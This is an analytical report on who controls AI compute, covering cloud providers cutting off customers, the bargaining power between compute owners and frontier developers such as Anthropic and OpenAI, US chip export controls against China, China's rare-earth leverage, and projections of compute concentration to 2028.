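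Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to make Amazon restore service to Parler while the case continued (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). Parler argued that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach, but Amazon's standard terms also allowed immediate termination. The judge rejected the argument that the public interest favoured making Amazon host "abusive, violent content" (quoted in Legal IT Insider, *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*). On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones site that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt's *Parler loses early legal battle* (2021).

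The ruling didn't decide the whole lawsuit, and a customer that hadn't broken Amazon's rules would have had a better case. But American cloud companies have no general duty to serve everyone, unlike railroads, which US law came to treat as common carriers. A renter's protection comes mainly from its contract, and small customers have to accept the provider's standard terms.

The Dutch and Indian cases gave customers a little more. Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees demanded full access to the bank's Microsoft systems within 24 hours of a judgment, according to VBK, a Dutch law firm. Computable reports that Microsoft faced penalties of up to €100 million if it withheld important data. The case helped the trustees wind up the bank but came too late to save it. In Delhi, Microsoft restored Nayara's services before the judge had to rule. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara,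 Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that the court let Nayara return to court if the problem recurred. The lawsuit may have hastened Microsoft's decision, but Nayara's importance to India probably helped too.

### Losing a model

A customer can keep all its compute and still lose access to a model. Windsurf, which makes AI coding software, depended on direct access to Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of that access, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf stayed in business, bought some access to Claude through other providers, and steered users to other developers' models.

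OpenAI gave Cursor, another coding company, more notice. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August 2026, proposed ending Cursor's access to OpenAI's models on 12 November, 76 days later. In both cases, a developer didn't want to supply a business that a competitor owned or was trying to buy. In June 2026, Commerce Department restrictions on Claude Fable 5 also took a model away from customers without affecting their chips.

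Replacing a model can be expensive even when it is technically possible. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how they connected to GPT-3.5. A customer may find no exact substitute for a model, but it can usually get a rough one quickly. Compute does have exact substitutes, since a B300 chip does the same work in any well-run data center, but a developer that suddenly needs 200,000 of them may find that nobody has that many to spare.

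### Leverage short of a cutoff

When chips are scarce, an owner can give its own products priority over renters. In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that new capacity went first to products such as Copilot, then to research teams, and finally to Azure, its cloud business. She said that if Azure had received all the chips installed in the previous two quarters, it would have grown by more than 40%, rather than the reported 39%.

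Anthropic faces the same risk. FinanzNachrichten's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports that the company has struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as they increasingly view it as a competitor. Rivalry may explain part of this, but Anthropic's demand has grown so fast that it would probably run short with friendly suppliers too. Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". It would be evidence of discrimination if an owner gave Anthropic less capacity than its contract promised, or treated it worse than customers who paid the same price.

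Owners can also raise prices. Epoch AI found that by May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and suggested that Anthropic might be paying SpaceX a large premium for Colossus. At \$2 per H100-hour, \$15 billion a year would rent the equivalent of about 860,000 H100s, nearly three times the capacity of Colossus 1. But the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, so the premium may be much smaller than this suggests.

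An exclusive contract gives a compute owner more control because the renter can't buy from anyone else. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, so OpenAI could use other suppliers without offering Microsoft the business first, but OpenAI also committed to buying \$250 billion of Azure services.

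Equity gives Amazon and Google little formal control over Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts Amazon's economic stake at about 9%, with notes that could convert into another 11%, and Google's at 6.6% or more. Both holdings are capped, though each company can waive its own cap. Neither company can vote these shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A compute owner with a large stake in Anthropic also has a reason to keep it healthy, since the owner would bear part of the loss if Anthropic's value fell.

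The cloud companies' role as resellers may matter more than their role as chip suppliers. Their customers can buy Claude through existing cloud accounts, and Hindustan Times reports that such sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms. They also learn about its compute needs, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this could help them plan how to compete with it. A cloud company could therefore weaken Anthropic by promoting its own model to customers while still supplying every chip it had promised.

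### The cost of leaving

Long contracts protect a renter's supply but make it expensive to leave. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in \$276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus commits it to pay Google at least \$121.3 billion, Amazon \$110.0 billion and Microsoft \$44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Payments fall due only as the clouds deliver the capacity. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon \$110 b* explains that Anthropic can cancel the Amazon agreement, which runs until April 2036, only if Amazon materially breaches it. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference.

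Suppose a renter plans to use $V$ chip-hours at its current price $p$ and still owes a minimum payment of $M$. A rival owner offers the same chips for $p'$, and moving the work costs $K$. Leaving completely saves money only if

$$(p-p')V > M+K$$

If the renter planned to spend exactly its minimum ($pV=M$), it would lose money by moving even if the rival's chips were free. If it planned to spend twice the minimum, the rival would have to charge less than half the current price. But the renter can send any work above the minimum elsewhere without paying for it twice. The commitments therefore make existing work much harder to move than new work, and a fast-growing developer can still make owners compete for a large part of its business.

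The moving cost $K$ also depends on the renter. Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and spent years building software that assigns work among them. This lowers its moving cost, but Anthropic still tells investors that moving to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its compute less efficient. Moving is much harder for a startup that has written all its software for Google's TPUs.

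### What regulators have found

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity, shares of revenue and some rights of consultation or exclusivity. They also required the developers to spend much of the invested money on the investor's own cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could raise switching costs and give cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and the study imposed no new rules.

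In July 2025, an inquiry into the wider cloud market by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. It also found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, and that fees for moving data and technical incompatibilities made switching harder. The inquiry recommended that the authority investigate in early 2026 whether to give the two companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on how they treat customers. The recommendation did not bind either company.

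The European Commission opened two investigations in November 2025 into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, and a third into whether that law suits cloud services. It aimed to finish the first two by November 2026. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban charges for switching cloud providers.

These inquiries provide good evidence that ordinary cloud customers find it hard to leave their providers. They are weaker evidence about a frontier developer, which can negotiate its own terms and pay engineers to adapt its models to new chips. Rules on switching fees would also do little for a developer whose main obstacle is a shortage of chips or a \$110 billion minimum payment.

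### What owners need from renters

Owners also depend on their largest renters. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it had \$625 billion of contracted business still to deliver, about 45% of it (roughly \$280 billion) from OpenAI. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would have to find other customers for much of the capacity it was building. Amazon, by contrast, could cut off Parler with no noticeable effect on its revenue.

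OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced this dependence by renting from several suppliers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, adding to its capacity from Microsoft and others. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave, and Zvi relays a Wall Street Journal report of deals worth up to \$86 billion with two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Each supplier knows that Anthropic can send new work elsewhere, although that threat is weaker when no supplier has spare capacity.

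Anthropic also wants more control over its own sites. Forlini describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land and electricity and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute for \$125.2 billion over five years. This would make Anthropic less dependent on the big cloud companies' decisions about capacity. But it would still be a renter, and Forlini lists Google and Amazon among the companies offering to help finance its infrastructure.

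The balance of bargaining power between owners and renters depends on supply and demand for chips. When chips sit idle, a customer that can fill a whole data center has a lot of bargaining power. In a shortage, the owner can find another tenant or use the chips itself. Rising rents in 2026 suggest that owners currently have the advantage, at least in negotiations over new capacity.

### Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

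SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is the best evidence of how a compute owner treats a direct rival. SpaceX had technical reasons to want a tenant. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), it had trouble with slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centers. Colossus 1 mixes several types of Nvidia chip, which made it poorly suited to training SpaceX's own model, Grok, but Anthropic could use it for inference. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic had been rationing usage before the lease and raised users' limits afterwards.

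The terms give Anthropic a lot of compute but little assurance of keeping it. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). Musk later described the agreement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports him saying that SpaceX asked for the short term and might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out.

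Musk also said SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, points out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Musk's public post isn't a contract, and a court might read the agreement more narrowly than he does. But Anthropic would have a strong reason to avoid a dispute with SpaceX, because it would have to find hundreds of thousands of chips in three months if it lost the compute.

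So far, both sides have expanded the deal. By October 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to \$120.5 billion into 2029 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms). The payments will reach about \$3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December. At \$9.3 billion a quarter, they would exceed the \$5.6 billion Anthropic spent on compute from all its suppliers in the second quarter of 2026. Even if its spending on other suppliers has doubled since then, SpaceX would account for about 45% of the total. Amazon's commitment averages \$11 billion a year, compared with \$37 billion for SpaceX. Anthropic may therefore depend most, for now, on SpaceX, which wanted to be able to leave the deal quickly.

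If SpaceX did leave, the damage would depend partly on how fast Anthropic's other capacity was growing. A developer that loses a fraction $f$ of its compute, and whose remaining compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, needs this many years to return to its former size:

$$t=\frac{\ln\left(1/(1-f)\right)}{\ln g}$$

A developer whose compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, would need about five months to recover from losing 45% of it. If its compute only doubled each year, recovery would take about ten months. Spending is a rough guide to compute, particularly if SpaceX charges a premium, and the calculation assumes that no other owner takes advantage of the emergency. A five-month delay would matter a great deal to Anthropic, though it wouldn't destroy the company, because open models trail the leaders by about five months.

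### What this means for a frontier developer

The publicly known cutoffs mostly hit customers that were small, sanctioned or in trouble for what they published. A hyperscaler would find it much harder to drop OpenAI or Anthropic for purely commercial reasons, because it would lose huge contracts and face a well-funded lawsuit. But OpenAI or Anthropic would also find it harder to recover. Parler took five weeks to return even though it needed only ordinary servers, and OpenAI could not replace the chips Microsoft supplies on the open market in that time.

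Having several suppliers helps much less when a government causes the cutoff. Amsterdam Trade Bank used both Microsoft and Amazon, and the same sanctions led both to cut off its services. An American order could likewise cut a frontier developer off from several suppliers.

The main commercial danger for a frontier developer is therefore probably losing out when it negotiates a renewal or asks for new chips, rather than a sudden cutoff. Outsiders may never hear about these losses. Public cases are a biased sample, because an owner whose threat succeeds has no need to cut the developer off. Smaller AI developers are in a worse position because owners have the same incentives toward them, and they usually have neither several suppliers nor enough business to make an owner hesitate.

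The evidence so far should modestly raise estimates of compute owners' power over small developers. It should lower estimates of any single hyperscaler's power to ruin OpenAI or Anthropic, because both have alternatives and their compute suppliers need the revenue. Those estimates should go back up if SpaceX takes Colossus back during a shortage and Anthropic cannot replace it, or if owners start requiring exclusivity or a say in what a developer releases in exchange for access to new chips. They should fall further if Anthropic Direct comes to supply much of Anthropic's compute on leases that no rival can end early, or if developers without special partnerships can rent large clusters at the prices the leading developers pay.

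## Whether control of chipmaking could give one nation lasting dominance

Owners of compute, such as Google, depend on suppliers for AI chips, and companies in a few countries control the hardest stages of making them. A government that could decide who gets those companies' products might keep a rival short of compute for years without owning any data centers. The United States has been trying to limit China's compute in this way since 2022.

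### Five stages that are slow to copy

| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate share | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Almost all leading AI chips | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% together | South Korea, United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 65% of AI compute sold by the end of 2025 | United States |
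| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | About three quarters | United States (Siemens EDA has a German parent) |

ASML took about two decades to make its EUV machines work. They print chips with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best older "deep ultraviolet" machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China. Chinese factories therefore expose each fine layer several times with older machines, which is slower and riskier. Epoch AI expects SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

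TSMC is hard to copy because so much of its advantage lies in yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, with $D$ of them per square centimetre, the share of dies of area $A$ that escape them is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026, to improve its yield. Each die is about 4 cm², compared with about 6.65 cm² in the earlier 910C. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the smaller dies would be flawless, but only 26% of the larger ones. Manufacturers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the broken parts. TSMC is also ahead in packaging. By 2028 it plans packages about two and a half times as large as this year's, which would let Nvidia put more logic and memory into each one.

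HBM is slow to copy because stacking its dies and wiring them together is complex. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, finds that no Chinese company makes it in volume yet, although Huawei ships its own HBM from an unnamed source.

Nvidia's lead comes from software as well as chips, since developers have spent years writing programs for its CUDA platform. Huawei's most powerful chip, the 950DT, has about half the 8-bit performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But the 950DT matches Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar at the prices Epoch assumes, \$20,000 for the 950DT and \$40,000 for the B300. Huawei's chips would therefore put a Chinese company at less of a disadvantage in inference than their 8-bit performance suggests, if Huawei could get enough memory to build them.

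Design software lets engineers lay out billions of transistors and check that a particular factory can make them. Its suppliers have worked with TSMC for decades to refine it. The US government cut off sales of the software to China in May 2025 and restored them in July as part of trade negotiations.

### How American law reaches companies abroad

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks of money, data and goods tend to run through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian messaging system for banks, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

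The US government has direct authority over Nvidia and the design software companies, and it reaches foreign companies such as ASML and TSMC through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, US export law covers an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment and the item is going to a country, customer or use that the rule names. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so TSMC needs a US licence to make an advanced chip for Huawei, even if the chip never enters the United States.

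Chinese companies can't avoid the rule by using a foreign subsidiary. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that since October 2023 the rule has covered controlled chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. American officials can't search a factory in Taiwan, but TSMC would have a lot to lose by defying them, since it needs American equipment and most of its largest customers are American.

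### From the first controls to November 2026

The US export controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. They also limited what Americans anywhere could do to help Chinese chipmakers, even when no American product was involved, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). A year later, the Commerce Department added a limit on performance density so that buyers couldn't get the same result by combining many smaller chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment to the controls, and extended its authority over goods made abroad, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

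Policy on chip sales has been much less steady. The US government restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but then Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it. About 700,000 of the chips were left idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains that a rule issued in January capped sales to China at half the quantity shipped to US customers, required a third party to test the chips in the United States, and imposed a 25% tariff as they passed through. By May the US government had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that no chips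 had arrived. *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), from the news aggregator HeadTopics, puts total approvals at 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips out of 3.4 million requested.

This time Beijing was the main obstacle. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported \$2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping without saying why. At the server prices of a year earlier, 600,000 H200s would have cost over \$20 billion, far more than the reported sales, so either Nvidia had not booked most of them as sales that quarter or the reported stockpile is too large.

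On 16 November the Commerce Department addressed chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its new rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data center anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule combines linked sites when applying the threshold, and treats a data center's refusal to provide information about its customers as knowledge of a prohibited use. The rule gives Washington both of the effects Farrell and Newman describe, because it can refuse licences and because the records that suppliers have to collect would show who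 rents large amounts of compute.

The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise that export law did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The department had also urged Congress to grant it this power, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

### The argument for lasting dominance

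The case that these controls could give the United States lasting dominance has four links:

1. Denying China chips and equipment limits its compute.
2. Limited compute holds back the capability of its AI.
3. The gap compounds, because better AI helps the leader build still better AI.
4. The leader uses its advantage to make catching up impossible.

Amodei's case for withholding American chips from China rests on the first two. He also takes seriously the possibility that an authoritarian government might do the fourth. Hindustan Times quotes his fear that such a government would use more powerful models "to achieve permanent military superiority". The same reasoning applies to any country with a large enough lead, including a democratic one.

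### How far denial has limited China's compute

The evidence for the first link is strong. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent in computing power to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output of computing power would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across Epoch's estimated ranges.

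Memory is the tightest limit. Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips would use Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million would use slower memory, and the rest would use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Downing's finding that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume suggests that even 240,000 may be optimistic. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But by then Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so with Chinese memory alone Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

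Logic dies are a smaller problem than they were. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) forecasts that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, more than enough for millions of Ascend dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for \$12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports a target of 100,000 within two years, but its starting figure is less than half of SemiAnalysis', so outsiders evidently don't know SMIC's capacity precisely. It also reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does on comparable processes.

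Enforcement has had large gaps. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, all of which the controls were supposed to keep from the company. Smugglers brought at least US\$1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia AI chips worth US\$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025). Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of that year, but black-market prices suggest that smuggling falls well short of demand. CNA's source said that sellers were asking about \$900,000 for a server with eight H200s in October 2026, three times the price a year before.

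Renting chips abroad may have been a larger gap in the export controls. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there served Chinese customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia \$44 billion to \$62 billion of revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If all of that revenue came from B300s at \$40,000 each, it would represent roughly 2.6 million to 3.7 million H100e, or three to four times Huawei's output for 2026. The real amount is smaller because some of the revenue comes from networking equipment, but closing this route could still matter more than anything SMIC does next year.

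Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the rule wouldn't reduce total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. Denying chips to China therefore leaves more for everyone else, and American companies are the most likely buyers.

Sellers can also get around the controls legally by selling weaker products. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, worth over \$35 billion at list prices. The performance density limit was meant to prevent this kind of bulk purchase.

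China's own government is partly responsible for the country's shortage of compute. Beijing kept out H200 chips despite demand from Chinese companies. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit performance as an H100, so 600,000 H200s would provide as much compute as about eight months of Huawei's production. A fair estimate of the effect of American controls should exclude the compute that China has chosen to go without.

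### Whether less compute has meant weaker models

The second link is much weaker, at least for the best models. Hindustan Times cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. It also reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) claims to have trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If that is true, Chinese hardware is good enough to train a competitive model, though a developer has a strong incentive to advertise such a result. The 2.7% figure may also understate the gap, because models with similar test scores can differ greatly in how much difficult work they can do.

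Amodei blames distillation for the narrow gap, and it does explain part of the result. But a follower that progresses through distillation needs a leader to copy, so a narrow gap is consistent with his claim that China can't overtake the United States.

Beijing's decisions also suggest that Chinese chips are weakest in training. CNA cites a report that officials were willing to let companies import some H200s to train models but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and that the Ascend 950PR is better suited to V4's inference than to training.

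China's compute shortage shows up more clearly in how much AI its developers can provide. Moonshot, for example, paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of a similar model.

### How a tenfold gap changes over time

Suppose a rival starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, and let $k$ be the rival's annual growth factor divided by the leader's. After $t$ years, the rival's compute as a share of the leader's is

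$$R_t = 0.1 \times k^t$$

The table uses three values of $k$. Its last column assumes that the leader's stock starts at 100 units and grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock has recently. The initial gap is 90 units.

| Relative growth ($k$) | Rival's share after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Gap in units after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 11,500 |
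| 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10,700 |
| 1.25 | 15.6% | 30.5% | 93% | 8,300 |

The absolute gap grows enormously in every case, even when the rival is catching up proportionally. People who say the gap is compounding may mean only this, which is true of any two quantities that grow fast. The rival's level as a share of the leader's matters more for relative power. If that share stays at a tenth, the rival is always about 2.4 years behind, because tenfold growth takes that long at 2.6-fold a year. If growth slowed to 1.3-fold a year for both, the same share would put the rival almost nine years behind.

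China is in a slightly better position than the rival in the example, with about a seventh as much compute as the United States. But its domestic supply of new chips suggests an outcome like the first row's or worse. Suppose a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could add only 4% as much as the leader each year, which is roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's. The rival would have 6.3% as much compute as the leader after one year and 4.9% after two, and the figure would then level off near 4%. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is crude, because China also gets chips from other Chinese designers, smugglers and legal imports, while Nvidia sells to many countries and American companies also buy Google's and Amazon's chips.

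The leader's advantage in chips doesn't compound if the rival's share of new chips levels off. For the third link to hold, that share would have to keep falling, or the leader's AI would have to speed up the leader's research by more than it helps the rival. The second condition is the main uncertainty in the argument. A rival that can distill or steal the leader's models gets some of the benefit of the leader's research, and Chinese models are only months behind although China is about two years behind in compute. If Chinese models began to fall further behind while the controls held, that would be the best evidence yet for the third link.

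### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that US chip controls are strengthening the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from \$7.5 billion to \$12 billion. These sales pay for research, and customers such as DeepSeek are also improving Huawei's software.

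The controls have probably sped up China's switch to domestic chips, but those chips can take a large share of an undersupplied market without providing much compute. H200 prices wouldn't have tripled if Chinese chips were an adequate replacement. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials came to think limited H200 sales could slow China's push for independence. Beijing's refusal to let most of the chips in is evidence against that view. It suggests that China will protect its own chipmakers whatever Washington allows, so relaxing the controls would give China more compute without doing much to slow its chip industry.

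Huawei's main hope of overcoming its density limit is LogicFolding, a design method that stacks layers of logic. Epoch expects the first Ascend chip that uses it to arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia's own stacked chips.

### China's hold on rare earths

China has chokepoints of its own. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also supplied 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in power and radio chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

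Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, and in October it announced a rule very similar to the American one. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export goods that contained more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

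The threat got results. After Trump and Xi met that month, China suspended the October controls and the United States agreed to delay its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted companies (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). The April licensing system stayed in force. CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実* cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that rare-earth exports to the United States remain about 75% below their earlier level.

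However, rare earths haven't given China a veto over American policy. Beijing threatened countermeasures after the November 2026 rule on rented compute. But a week later it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027 (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Because the extension is short, Beijing can use the threat again in the next round of talks.

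Other countries know how to refine rare earths, and the obstacles are mostly cost, pollution and several years of construction. EUV lithography is much harder to reproduce. China's chokepoint will therefore probably weaken sooner than the Dutch one, particularly if Beijing uses it often enough to make new refineries worth paying for.

### Several countries hold the chokepoints

No single nation controls chipmaking. It depends on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers, and on Japanese companies, which make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires. American companies have a large share, but they mainly supply designs, software and some of the factory equipment.

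A country needs access to every stage of the supply chain to make frontier chips, so losing any one can stop it. This helps Washington against China. If South Korea resumed HBM sales, for example, SMIC would still lack EUV machines. But the United States depends on the same foreign suppliers. It can use its foreign direct product rule to keep ASML and TSMC from selling to China, but not to force the Dutch or Taiwanese governments to supply America.

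The most serious weakness in American dominance is its dependence on peace around Taiwan, which China claims as its own. A Chinese blockade could cut TSMC's exports while SMIC kept working, and China would then lead in new production of advanced chips despite its poor yields. The United States would still have the world's largest stockpile, but that advantage would shrink as the chips aged.

### What lasting dominance would require

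The United States would first have to keep China's share of new compute low well into the 2030s, by which time China might have its own lithography machines and stacked chips. Several American presidents would have to keep policy consistent, and allied governments would have to cooperate even though their companies lose sales in China. Recent policy gives little reason to expect such consistency. Days after his administration restricted rented compute, Trump suggested in an interview that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

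The lead would also have to produce something that China couldn't copy or undo. A few months' advantage in models isn't enough. A military advantage might be, but it would have to overcome China's nuclear weapons, which can deter an attack without any AI chips. National dominance would concentrate power in a small group only if that group controlled the leading country's compute and nobody in that country could limit the group's power.

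The production figures are a reason to expect more compute to concentrate in the United States and allied countries over the next few years. Permanent control by one nation looks less likely, given the performance of Chinese models, the repeated changes in American policy and China's leverage over rare earths. It would become more likely if Chinese models fall further behind each year while the November rule holds. It would become even less likely if Chinese companies produce HBM in volume before 2028, if SMIC gets working EUV machines, or if an allied government breaks with Washington over sales to China.

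## Where compute ownership is heading by 2030

Limits on chipmaking will probably keep most new AI compute in the United States and allied countries for several years. It is much less clear which companies will end up with it. Two developers may use a growing share of the world's compute even as ownership spreads from the hyperscalers to new builders.

### How far two developers' share can grow

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI gave a simple illustration of where this might lead. Suppose the two companies start with 20%, their compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and the world's grows threefold. After $t$ years their share is

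$$\text{share}(t) = 0.2 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The table shows this path from the end of 2025. The last two columns assume that the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026.

| End of year | Share of all compute (4× and 3×) | Share of compute added that year (4× and 3×) | Share of all compute (4× and 2.6×) | Share of all compute (3× and 2.6×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
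| 2025 | 20% | – | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 30% | 31% | 23% |
| 2027 | 36% | 40% | 47% | 27% |
| 2028 | 47% | 53% | 73% | 31% |
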